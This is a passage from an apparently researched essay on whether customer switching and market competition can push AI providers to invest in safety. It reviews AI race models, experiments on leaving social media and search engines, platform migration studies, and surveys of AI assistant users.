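A newcomer with a laxer threshold can therefore overtake the incumbent with less data, and could do so even if the incumbent's data were unlimited. In the middle range of the results, when the incumbent doubles its data, the newcomer needs only about 68% more, based on an estimate from real language models. That makes the market easier to enter, but customers who switch for better performance move to the less safe company. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as the two thresholds get closer. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that the newcomer's threshold is laxer, and their model doesn't include a newcomer that competes on safety.

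Models of an AI race go further, because a company that skips precautions can win the whole market. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, describe two companies racing to bring a new AI capability to market. Suppose skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 50% risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Ignoring the direct cost of precautions, and counting the prize for winning a careful race as 1, the expected payoffs are:

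| | Rival is careful | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Company skips precautions | 0.75 | 0.375 |

A company expects a higher payoff if it skips precautions, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip them and expect 0.375 each, although they would have expected 0.5 each if both had been careful. At this speed advantage, the companies' incentives conflict with their joint interest when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. (The paper prints the underlying inequalities the wrong way round, but its payoffs imply this range.) Customers' only role in the model is to buy from whichever company finishes first, whether or not it took precautions.

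Competing companies would have less reason to sacrifice safety for performance if customers refused to buy unsafe products. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that divide computing power between safety and performance. The performance a company gives up for safety is its "safety tax". They note that this tax may be small or absent where the market rewards only safe products, and give the example of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that drove well but crashed often. Customers don't have the same reason to reject a chatbot that helps them but harms somebody else.

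Adding companies can make an AI race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. They may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

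*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, using illustrative numbers. The companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow down too, but by less. Gan took the speed and danger of the race from a scenario and chose the strength of commercial competition to produce that speed, so the figures don't measure how much competition adds to real risk. The model also leaves out what the companies earn from serving customers during the race.

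Other race models have less gloomy outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two companies always race when the danger of disaster is low but hold back when it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible. Holding back is harder if companies can hide what their unreleased models can do, because neither can be sure the other has slowed down. In this model, companies hold back because they fear a disaster that would hit them both, and customers play no part in that restraint.

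Lock-in can also lead companies to release AI systems too early. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), two companies can release a new AI system now or test it privately and release it later. Whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market, partly because customers find it hard to switch afterwards. Both may then release early even if they would make more money together by waiting. When a rival's release would reveal whether the technology is safe, a company may instead wait too long and let the rival take the risk. The profitable locked-in provider in the earlier table had a reason to protect its customers' trust, but companies still competing for that position have a reason to skip tests.

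### When competition helps

Adding delay to the safety-programme example shows why easy switching can work for safety or against it. Suppose the programme also delays new models, and a share d of customers leave for a faster rival. The provider now keeps the programme if

p × x × M ≥ C + d × M.

If 5% of the contested provider's customers leave over the delay, it loses $100 million on top of the programme's $110 million cost. The total of $210 million is more than the $120 million it expects to lose from a failure, so it cuts the programme. The more profitable locked-in provider might lose only 0.2% of its customers to the delay, which would cost it $30 million. Its total cost of $140 million is still below the $150 million it expects to lose from a failure, so it keeps the programme.

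Customers of a provider that faces competition can switch more easily, but they leave over delays as well as failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that a company which holds back a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals. Customers can also respond to delay more easily than to poor safety, because anyone can see that a rival has released a new model, while a safety failure can prompt switching only if it happens and becomes public.

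Competition therefore helps most when customers can recognise a failure, suffer from it, and are more likely to leave over it than over a slower or stricter product. The provider also has to earn enough from them to care about losing them. Most of these conditions hold for Tsoy's deployers, because accidents raise their own costs and a safer deployer takes sales from its rivals. None hold in the race described by Bova and colleagues, because speed alone decides who gets the customers. Stronger competition in that race would make companies even less likely to take precautions, and customers who switched to the winner would be rewarding the company that skipped them.

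## Experiments on leaving social media and search engines

The economic models assume values for how much customers care about having other users on the same product and how hard it is to switch. Economists have also measured both by offering people money to leave real products. The best of these experiments studied social media apps and search engines, so their results apply only partly to AI assistants.

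### The price of leaving TikTok and Instagram

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. People tend to exaggerate when they think they are bargaining, so the experiment gave students a reason to answer honestly. Each student accepted or refused a series of amounts, which narrowed the lowest payment they would take to within $20. A computer would then draw an offer for one randomly chosen student at each university. If the offer was above that student's minimum, the student would deactivate the app and receive the full offer. Otherwise, the student would keep the app and receive no payment.

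Suppose a student would leave for $40 but claims to need $80. The claim can't raise the payment, because the computer sets it. But if the computer offers $60, the student misses a deal that would have left them $20 better off.

The students put a value on three situations. The table gives the average among current users of each app.

| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
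| The student leaves and nobody else does | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have offered all other participants at the university money to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants at the university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These amounts come from the revised manuscript of November 2024 and differ slightly from those in earlier drafts. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, gives the same amounts and cites the published article as its source.

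The average user values TikTok at $55 while everyone else stays on it, and at $39 when many fellow students might leave. This 29% drop is a measure of the network effect. The drop for Instagram is 21%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since some classmates would refuse the money and friends elsewhere would stay on the apps.

The last row compares a campus that uses the app with one that doesn't. One randomly chosen student would decide for everyone, and the researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so the student didn't need to worry about them. Even without being paid themselves, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users chose to have everyone leave. The median Instagram user would have needed about $10 to accept a shutdown, while the median TikTok user would have paid about $10 for it. The 2026 brief states that a majority of participants would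 pay to deactivate the platforms, which is true of TikTok but not of Instagram.

### Why using a product doesn't show approval

Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap. People in a trap use a product because going without it while others have it would be worse, yet they would be better off if nobody had it. Let X be the share of other people who use the product, u(1, X) the value to one person of using it and u(0, X) the value to the same person of going without. If a world without the product counts as zero, a person is trapped by a free product when

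u(0, X) < u(1, X) < 0.

The TikTok averages give rough values for u(1, X) and u(0, X). Users would pay $24 to have the app gone from campus, so u(1, X) is −$24. They would need to be paid $55 to quit while others stay, so u(0, X) is $55 lower, at −$79. The average user is worse off because TikTok exists and would be even worse off quitting alone. Economists usually set u(0, X) at zero, which would make the $55 look like a benefit from TikTok.

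When users who said they would prefer a world without the app explained why they still used it, fear of missing out came up in 76% of the answers about Instagram and 40% of those about TikTok. A third of the TikTok answers also mentioned addiction. The students placed a clearly positive value on navigation apps such as Google Maps, even when asked whether everyone should give them up, and only 5% wanted a world without them, so they were not simply expressing a dislike of technology companies.

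In a trap, a large and loyal user base is not evidence that customers are satisfied, though companies often treat it that way. A company can even gain by making life worse for people who leave. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so people without an iPhone stand out.

A trap may also be harder to escape than the coordination problems in the theoretical models. In Farrell and Saloner's account, once all users have moved to a better product, they are glad to stay. But about 70% of TikTok and Instagram users still wanted money to leave even when their classmates had received the same offer. If a whole campus agreed to quit TikTok, many students would be tempted to go back, even with fewer people on it, and each student who returned would make staying away less pleasant for the rest.

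There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. No campus shut down its accounts, because the plan required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up and none came close enough to run it. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of a shutdown at 45% on average. Students also couldn't give a value below zero in the first two questions, but the averages for quitting alone stay positive (at $38 and $19) even if every student who asked for no money would have paid over $200 to quit.

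Selection bias is a bigger problem. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed, so the people most attached to it are probably missing from the sample. The participants were also mostly women and answered during the summer holidays. And while 60% of TikTok users chose the four-week campus shutdown, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok.

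### Leaving together and coming back

In January 2025, when a US ban on TikTok looked likely, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young American TikTok users how much they would need to be paid to give up another app (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat). Each user answered for two scenarios, one in which they alone left TikTok and one in which the ban removed everybody. The share of users who valued the other app more when everybody left exceeded the share who valued it less by 25 percentage points for Instagram and about 16 for each of the others. Users did not, on balance, value Snapchat more if only they left TikTok, but they clearly did under a ban.

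An experiment that moves one person at a time can therefore understate how attractive rivals become when users leave as a group. In a separate test, more than 800 students at the University of Chicago limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut, they spent almost nine more minutes on other social apps, compared with one to four in earlier studies of people who left individually. The test had no control group, and Bursztyn founded the company that supplied data for the research. If the pattern is real, users who leave together mostly move to similar products, which, as Hirschman warned, may have the same faults.

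People who leave a platform for a while may also return with a different opinion of it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), a randomly chosen group of users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their well-being improved, and after the experiment they used Facebook much less than the control group and put a lower value on it. So the payment people demand before leaving may overstate how much they will miss the platform. The experiment doesn't show whether the users had learned something about life without Facebook or had lost the habit.

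### Paying people to try Bing

Search engines are a closer match for chatbots than social media is, because people don't need their friends to use the same one. Yet Google handles about 90% of the world's searches. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues investigated why in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), a field experiment first reported in January 2025. They recruited 2,354 people in the US who searched on desktop or laptop computers, and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and stayed for the full two months, 96% of whom used Google at the start.

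Different groups of Google users received different treatments:

| Treatment | Bing's share of searches while the payment lasted | Bing's share weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine, with instructions for setting it | No payment | 2.5% |
| $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then a free choice | 60% | 22% |
| $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then no further contact | 73% | 40% |

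Comparing the rows separates the reasons people stay with Google. Almost everyone in the first group chose Google, even though they had to make a choice and had help carrying it out, so neither forgetfulness nor inconvenience explains why they stayed.

The people who were paid to use Bing for two weeks then made the same free choice, and a third of those who had switched kept Bing. In a later survey, 66% of those who kept it said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Many gave both reasons, so the experiment can't fully separate misjudged quality from habit, but either way they had to use Bing before they would choose it.

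The two-day group never had to choose again, and many stayed with Bing for that reason. Among those who still used it two months later and answered the survey, 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% preferred Bing.

A $1 payment was enough to raise Bing's share to 31% for two weeks, so many users were close to indifferent between the two search engines. But a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25. If safety works like other kinds of quality, a small difference in it could move the nearly indifferent users, but hardly any realistic difference would move those who stayed with Google at $25.

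### Habit, beliefs, inattention and data

Allcott and colleagues combine these reasons in a model. In simplified notation, the share of people who use a search engine other than their browser's default is

share = (1 − φ) × S(d − σ).

Here φ is the fraction of users who never reconsider their choice, d is how much better the remaining, attentive users believe the alternative to be, and σ is the switching cost, spread over time. S is the fraction of attentive users who would choose the alternative at a given d − σ, and it reflects differences in taste.

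The estimate of σ is less than one cent per two weeks. In the decision rule from the theory section, both the network effect n and the switching cost k are then close to zero, so users should leave for even a slightly better rival. They often don't, for two reasons the rule leaves out: about 34% never reconsider, and the rest act on beliefs about quality that can be wrong. The typical user of Chrome, Google's browser, would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before trying it and $2.99 afterwards. That 21-cent drop changes many users' choices because so many are nearly indifferent.

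The table shows the model's predictions for Google's share of US desktop searches on Google and Bing when one obstacle is removed at a time.

| Change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% |
| Everyone knows Bing's true quality | 79.7% |
| Both of these | 75.8% |
| Google gives Bing its search and click data | 88.9% |

Asking people to choose a search engine doesn't reduce Google's share. A few Chrome users move to Bing, but they are outweighed by people who move to Google from Bing, the default on Microsoft's Edge browser. People are still better off, since more of them get the search engine they prefer. Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share to about 50%, but it would cost users $73 a year each, because many who strongly prefer Google would never change back. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people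 to choose would cut Google's share to 74% with almost no harm to users.

Allcott and colleagues followed about 44,000 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. Results improved, but more and more slowly. They estimate that with all of Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%, and most Google users would not notice because they don't use Bing. This estimate is the most speculative part of the study, since it extrapolates from new search terms to common ones. The findings suggest that the feedback loop Hagiu and Wright attribute to search exists but is too weak to explain much of Google's lead.

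The browser extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page for half of the people who were paid $10 to use Bing for two weeks. They rated Bing clearly lower than the others did, yet its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. Internal experiments at Google, cited in the 2024 court ruling that it is a monopolist, similarly suggested that the company would not lose significant revenue if quality fell significantly. Evidently, customers can notice that a product has become worse and still leave in numbers too small to worry the company.

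The sample was richer and better educated than American adults in general, and people who answer surveys for money may respond more strongly to a $10 offer than others would. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation, three of the other researchers used to work at Microsoft's research division, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data.

### What carries over to AI assistants

Much of what the students said about TikTok and Instagram depends on other people using them, so it doesn't apply to assistants, which are more like navigation apps in this respect. TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave when their classmates might leave too. That figure is more relevant to assistants because part of it reflects entertainment and habit, and assistants can also be entertaining and habit-forming.

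Assistants could still create a different kind of trap. A student might prefer that nobody used AI for coursework but use it to avoid getting lower marks than classmates who do. Bursztyn and colleagues found hints of similar traps outside social media. In a separate survey with no money at stake, 44% of people who owned a luxury brand preferred a world without it, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year. But this kind of trap would keep the student using AI in general, and a safer provider's assistant would work just as well.

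The findings on search apply more directly to AI assistants. Many people start using an assistant because it came with their phone, browser or office software, and some will never reconsider it. A screen that asks them to choose an assistant would probably change little if they had tried only one and assumed it was the best. But people who already use several chatbots have less to learn from a trial. Switching costs were near zero for search engines, but they are likely to be higher for an assistant that has stored a year of its user's conversations.

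People learn less about a product's safety from trying it than about other aspects of its quality. Two weeks of using Bing were enough for people to judge whether its results were useful, but using a chatbot for two weeks would rarely reveal how carefully its provider had tested it. A trial could even lead customers to switch to a less safe chatbot if it were quicker or more flattering.

Students and paid survey takers also choose only for themselves, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a deployer would do after signing a contract and building its software around one model. Experiments of this size cannot show how a provider responds to losing customers, because TikTok and Google would hardly notice a few hundred people leaving for a few weeks. The participants also weren't leaving over safety.

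## Studies of users who left social networks and online communities

Some researchers have studied people who left social networks and online communities without being paid to, often because they objected to something the company had done. These departures are closer to a boycott of an unsafe AI provider than the experiments on TikTok and Bing, which paid people to leave products they had no particular complaint about. However, those who left risked losing contacts and communities, a risk most chatbot users do not face.

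### Twitter users who tried Mastodon

Elon Musk took over Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. Some users disliked him or expected more abuse and misinformation under his ownership, and many of them tried Mastodon, a network of independent servers whose users can follow each other. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) found that daily sign-ups to Mastodon rose and fell with the number of prominent tweets about Musk and Twitter (correlation 0.74).

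In *Flocking to Mastodon*, Bin Zia, He and colleagues (2023) searched tweets and profiles for Mastodon usernames and identified 136,009 Twitter users who had advertised Mastodon accounts. Only 2.26% of them had deleted or deactivated their Twitter accounts when the researchers collected their posts from October and November. As a group, they posted more and more on Mastodon without tweeting any less. The 2.26% figure applies only to people who had advertised a Mastodon account, and they were probably much more likely to leave Twitter than the average user. At least one later paper mistakenly gives it as the share of all Twitter users who left.

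People who moved from Twitter to Mastodon left most of their contacts behind. On average, only 6% of the accounts that a mover followed on Twitter had also moved. The median mover had 744 followers on Twitter and 38 on Mastodon, though most had been on Mastodon for only about a month. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (2023) studied about 75,000 movers and found that only 30% of the links between them on Twitter reappeared on Mastodon.

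Twitter made it harder to use Mastodon alongside it. About 6% of the movers in the study by Bin Zia and colleagues had used programs that copied posts between the two sites, but in late November Twitter cut off the access these programs needed. In December it briefly banned links to Mastodon and several other rivals. A company that is losing users can therefore obstruct them instead of addressing their complaint.

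*The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2024) followed 7,542 academics who had put their names on public lists of scholars on Mastodon. The number who posted there fell 68%, from 7,505 in November 2022 to 2,398 in October 2023. Most of those whose Twitter accounts the researchers could check had gone back to Twitter. Academics with a long history on Twitter were more likely to stop using Mastodon, and those who had joined a server for their own field were more likely to stay. The academics in the study were enthusiasts who had moved together, so other users probably gave up sooner.

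### Academics who joined Bluesky

Bluesky works much more like Twitter than Mastodon does. It opened to the public in February 2024 with 3 million users and had 25.9 million by December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) searched Bluesky for accounts belonging to 276,431 academics who used Twitter. By December 2024, 18% of these academics had joined, with shares ranging from 13% in medicine and health to 31% in the arts and humanities. Academics were more likely to join if they used Twitter heavily or had tweeted about Twitter itself, affirmative action or artificial intelligence. The US presidential election in November 2024 set off the largest wave of sign-ups.

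By early 2025, only 18.6% of the academics who joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, or about 3% of all the academics in the study. Quelle and colleagues think the others were building a presence on Bluesky in case X became worse.

Among academics who had not joined Bluesky, 11.5% had deleted their X accounts and another 31.4% had stopped using theirs. Because far more academics stayed off Bluesky than joined it, this group accounts for nearly three-quarters of the deleted accounts. Some may have chosen a different rival, and others may have lost interest in social media. X would have had trouble telling which of these departures were related to its policies.

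People often join a platform soon after their contacts do. This may be because the contacts influenced them, or because friends tend to have similar opinions and read the same news. To separate the two explanations, Quelle and colleagues compared academics whose contacts had just joined Bluesky with similar academics whose contacts had not. A contact's move roughly doubled a person's chance of joining the next day, and the effect faded within a week. Without this matching, the influence of contacts would have looked about ten times as large. Even a doubled chance was small, because on an average day only about three in 10,000 of the academics not yet on Bluesky joined.

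A Brazilian court provided a second test when it suspended X in Brazil on 30 August 2024. About 7% of the Brazilian academics in the study joined Bluesky within 30 days. The ban did not apply to academics in other countries, but those who followed at least four Brazilians became over 7% more likely to join than those who followed none. Two-thirds of that increase came in the first week.

In the theoretical models, users wait for each other to go first, so a person might need to see many contacts leave before following them. Quelle and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of moves to Bluesky fitted this pattern. They estimate that in 64% of moves, each contact who joined separately raised the person's chance of joining, as with an infection, and that most of the rest were responses to public events. These shares are less certain than the matched comparison because they come from a computer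 model trained on simulated migrations. But the low share of people who waited for many contacts is plausible, because people who can keep their old accounts don't need to wait for everybody else.

Academics who moved from Twitter to Bluesky stayed active there 16% longer for every additional 10% of their available Twitter contacts that they followed on their first day. This suggests that tools for finding old contacts would help a rival keep its new users, although the keenest newcomers may simply have looked for more contacts and also stayed longer.

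Word could also spread that a safer chatbot was good enough. But the original provider would lose little if most people used the new chatbot in addition to the old one, as most of the academics did with Bluesky.

### Reddit in 2015 and 2023

Unpaid moderators run Reddit's discussion forums, which are called subreddits. In June 2015 Reddit banned five subreddits for hate speech and for antagonising other subreddits. In July it fired an employee whom many moderators relied on, and a revolt followed.

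Newell, Jurgens and colleagues (2016), in *User Migration in Online Social Networks*, measured activity on Reddit and 21 smaller rivals that summer. Activity rose suddenly on several rivals but hardly changed on Reddit. The researchers also looked for people with accounts on more than one site by matching unusual usernames, although up to two in five matches may have been wrong. Of about 20,000 people who had tried a rival, 55% visited briefly and never returned, and 36% kept using both sites. Only 9% were more active on a rival than on Reddit for at least two weeks.

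Reddit kept its users partly because of its small, specialised forums. Members of a rival site with a few thousand users could discuss the news or share jokes, but there were too few of them to keep a forum on an obscure hobby active.

Of the people who moved to Reddit's four most popular rivals, 92% went to Voat, whose users praised its tolerance of offensive material. Several of the banned communities had moved there together. People who still regularly used Reddit said hate speech was what they disliked most about it. Many of the users who left therefore punished Reddit for making its rules stricter, and their leaving may even have made the site more pleasant for those who stayed. An AI provider that added safeguards could lose customers in the same way.

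The second revolt began in 2023, when Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, which outside programs use to read and post on the site. Its chief executive said the main aim was to stop AI developers from training models on users' comments for free. But the charges also made popular third-party apps for reading Reddit too expensive to run, and these closed on 1 July.

In *Reddit Rehab*, Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025) followed 9,125 people who had posted in forums about six of the apps. On an average day, 22% fewer of them were active in the four months from August than in the four months before the protests. Waltenberger and colleagues describe this drop as 22% of the apps' users leaving because of the shutdown. That is probably too high, because about six people in the sample made their last comment on any ordinary day. But the shutdown clearly had some effect,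 since 331 people made their last comment on 30 June alone.

The loss of third-party apps had no visible effect on total activity in ten popular subreddits. Most people who lost their app could reach the same forums through Reddit's official one, so they switched apps and stayed on the site.

### People who say they will leave

Before the apps closed, some users threatened to leave Reddit if the company went ahead, and 45% of them did, according to Waltenberger and colleagues. People who announced that they were leaving X were less likely to follow through. Only about 20% of them stopped posting there, according to *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026), which examined users' anxiety about privacy. Unlike the Reddit users, who had lost apps they used every day, the X users could carry on as before.

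Facebook also saw more protest than departure in 2018. That March, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users without their consent. In a Pew Research Center survey a few months later, 26% of American users said they had deleted the Facebook app from their phone in the past year, and 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more. That year included months before the scandal, and deleting the app doesn't close an account. Facebook reported that its daily users grew from 1.40 billion at the end of 2017 to 1.52 billion a year later. The number in North America barely changed, and much of the growth came from other regions.

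Most studies of migration start with people who have moved, so they miss those who wanted to leave but stayed. Suppose 1,000 users want to leave a platform, 100 of them open an account with a rival, and 20 of those close the old one. A study of the 100 would find that 20% left, but only 2% of those who wanted to leave did. The research on academics and Reddit apps avoids part of this problem by including people who stayed, but it can't identify users who wanted to leave and never said so.

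### Fans who kept moving

Fans who write stories and make art about existing books, films and television series have moved between websites for three decades. Fiesler and Dym (2020), in *Moving Across Lands*, interviewed 28 of them and surveyed 1,886 who had been involved for at least ten years. For most websites, the most common reason for leaving was that another site was better. The main exception was LiveJournal, a blogging site that deleted users' journals without notice in 2007. Most of the fans who left LiveJournal cited its policies as a reason.

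FanFiction.net also deleted fans' work, mostly for sexual content, but its users left more slowly. Fiesler and Dym suggest that these users had nowhere suitable to go until fans built their own non-profit website, Archive of Our Own, which opened in 2008. Its values or policies attracted 65% of the people who joined. More than 1,500 of the survey participants had used it, and only three of them had stopped.

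Even these users, who had changed platforms before, found it hard to leave together. One participant described a game of "static chicken", in which friends refused to join a new site until their whole network had. About 80% of participants had lost touch with people in a move, and 60% had seen content disappear. The true losses are probably greater, because people who gave up on fandom altogether were unlikely to see the survey.

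Archive of Our Own solved the fans' problem without requiring the older websites to reform. Volunteers could build it because hosting stories is relatively cheap, but dissatisfied AI customers could hardly afford to train a leading model of their own.

In January 2025, TikTok users moved to the Chinese app RedNote as the US government threatened to ban TikTok. *Refugees of the Digital Space* (2025) describes how RedNote became the most downloaded app in the US. These users were trying to escape the ban and moved before TikTok's US business changed owners, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how users respond to a company's conduct or to a new owner.

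### Protest from within

Reddit's moderators had a stronger form of voice than ordinary users because they could close their forums. On 2 July 2015, the day Reddit fired an employee, they shut 2,278 subreddits, some with millions of members. They complained about poor communication and inadequate moderation tools. Eight days later the chief executive, Ellen Pao, resigned. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, credit the moderators with forcing her out, but the bans that had angered many other users remained.

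Her successor, Steve Huffman, was still in charge when the 2023 protests began. This time, moderators closed almost 7,000 subreddits on 12 June, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which describes an experiment that the blackout disrupted. Reddit had already exempted some non-commercial apps for disabled users from the new charges, but it kept the charges for other apps. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that Reddit replaced moderators of large subreddits who refused to reopen them.

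Moderators at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had more success that year. They went on strike because the company had stopped them from removing AI-generated posts, and after negotiations it let them do so again. Their demand may have been easier to accept because it would protect the quality of the site, whereas Reddit's moderators were asking the company to give up revenue. Both groups could also withhold work that the companies needed, and an ordinary chatbot user has no comparable power.

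Frey and Schneider distinguish two kinds of voice. Affective voice is an attempt to persuade or shame the people in charge, for example with a viral complaint. Effective voice produces a binding result under known rules, as a vote does. Online platforms provide plenty of affective voice but very little effective voice. A "like" or "mute" button lets users change what they see but doesn't give them a say in how the company runs the platform.

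Facebook tried effective voice in 2009, when it let users vote on changes to its policies. About 600,000 people voted, but the result would have been binding only if 30% of active users, or 60 million people, had voted. Facebook abolished the system in 2012. Frey and Schneider contrast this kind of system with a platform in Madrid, where the city council has to consider any proposal that 1% of the population supports. They acknowledge that users may not want to spend time governing a website. Turnout at Facebook could also have been low because users didn't know about the vote or disliked both options.

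Exit also puts less pressure on a company than it first appears to. Someone who leaves a Facebook group in disgust usually stays on Facebook, and the departure may even help the company by revealing more about what the person likes. Similarly, a customer who cancels ChatGPT may switch to another company's product that uses an OpenAI model.

### Communities that compete for members

Minecraft, a video game in which players build virtual worlds, provides a test of whether competition for members improves governance. Thousands of amateurs run their own servers, and players can switch between them very easily. Players keep the same identity when they move, which helps them stay in touch with friends. Each server's administrator sets its rules, often by installing small programs that prevent theft, punish vandals or limit the load on the computer.

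Frey and Sumner (2019), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, contacted 370,000 servers repeatedly over two years and analysed the 5,216 that met their conditions. They measured success by the number of players who returned at least once a week for four weeks. Only 35% of administrators ever attracted a group of regular players larger than themselves. Among servers designed for many players, those with more rules and those whose rules covered a wider range of problems tended to have more regulars. On small servers, extra rules made little difference.

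This pattern could arise because players prefer well-governed servers. But popular servers may also need more rules because they have more players to manage, and Frey and Sumner accept that their data can't rule this out. Administrators may also install rules because other servers have them, a possibility that *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) includes in its analysis.

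Frey and Sumner propose that players prefer a strong administrator because they can easily leave one they dislike. Their results provide little support for this. Rules that gave administrators more power were more common on larger servers, but they had no clear relationship with the number of regular players. Frey and Sumner also define success as keeping players, so their results can't show whether the rules were fair or protected anyone from harm.

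Conditions for competition were unusually good. Players had thousands of alternatives, and they could see when vandals had wrecked a server or too many players had slowed it down. AI customers have far fewer alternatives and much less information for judging them. The researchers also excluded large professional servers, which are run for profit and so have more in common with AI providers.

### Comparing the cases

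| Case | Main grievance | Available rival | Cost of moving | Lasting loss of users | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2022 | New owner and weaker moderation | Mastodon | Most contacts stayed behind | Small among known movers | No reversal |
| X, 2023–24 | New owner and politics | Bluesky | Low for people who kept both accounts | About 3% of academics joined Bluesky and deleted X | No reversal |
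| Reddit, 2015 | Banned communities and treatment of moderators | Voat and smaller sites | Loss of specialised forums | Too small to see in total activity | New chief executive, but the bans stayed |
| Reddit, 2023 | Closure of third-party apps | Few outside Reddit | Low for changing apps, high for leaving the site | Up to 22% of the apps' users | Limited exemptions |
| Facebook, 2018 | Misuse of personal data | None with the same friends on it | Loss of contacts | Too small to stop growth | Tighter limits on apps' access to data |
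| LiveJournal, from 2007 | Deleted journals and other policies | Dreamwidth, then Archive of Our Own | Lost contacts and content | Large among fans | Fans made their own rules elsewhere |

LiveJournal is the only one of these cases where a large share of a community left for good. Its users had a serious grievance and could move to rivals with policies designed to address it. Facebook made the clearest policy change, although most of its users stayed. Politicians and regulators were also putting pressure on the company, and the US Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion over privacy in 2019, so the change is weak evidence that losing users, or the fear of losing them, made Facebook more careful.

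The users also disagreed about what would make a platform safer. Many people left Twitter because they expected too little moderation, while many left Reddit and LiveJournal because they objected to too much. Companies that tried to win back all of these users would have had to make opposite changes to their moderation.

Most users of these platforms pay nothing, and the companies earn their money from advertisers, so advertisers can do much more damage by leaving. Musk said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half, a far greater loss than researchers have measured among its users. X still did not return to its old moderation policies, and in 2024 it sued a group of advertisers, accusing them of organising an illegal boycott.

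Paying AI customers, especially large deployers, have leverage more like that of advertisers than that of users of free platforms. Studies of people who left free platforms may therefore underestimate the pressure AI customers could apply if enough of them left.

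## Surveys and experiments on what AI users want from a provider

Paying customers can pressure an AI provider only over issues they care about enough to switch providers. Researchers have begun to ask AI users what those issues are, but most of their questions have been about privacy, price and the style of a chatbot's answers, and very few have been about safety.

### How many assistants people use

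Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Zou works for the company Profound and recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Zou used census data and surveys of AI adoption to estimate who the country's AI users are, then weighted the answers to match them. Weighting the answers to match all American adults would have given too much influence to groups that rarely use AI, because younger and better-educated people use it more. With Zou's weights, ChatGPT is the main assistant of 58% of users, compared with 52% if the weights match the general population.

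Gemini is the main assistant of 25% and Claude of 7%. Many more people had used them in the past month, 77% for Gemini and about a third for Claude. The figures for all eight assistants in the survey add up to an average of almost three per person. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task. Claude, for example, was the main assistant for 33% of those who used AI for coding.

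*Beyond Benchmarks*, a smaller survey from late 2025, concludes instead that users treat assistants as interchangeable and that switching costs are negligible. It drew its participants largely from online technology communities, and 82% of the 170 who gave complete answers had used at least two assistants in the past six months. They had used 2.8 on average. People in Zou's broader sample had used about as many, yet most still had a single main assistant for everything they did. Trying several assistants is therefore weak evidence that people would find it easy to leave the one they rely on.

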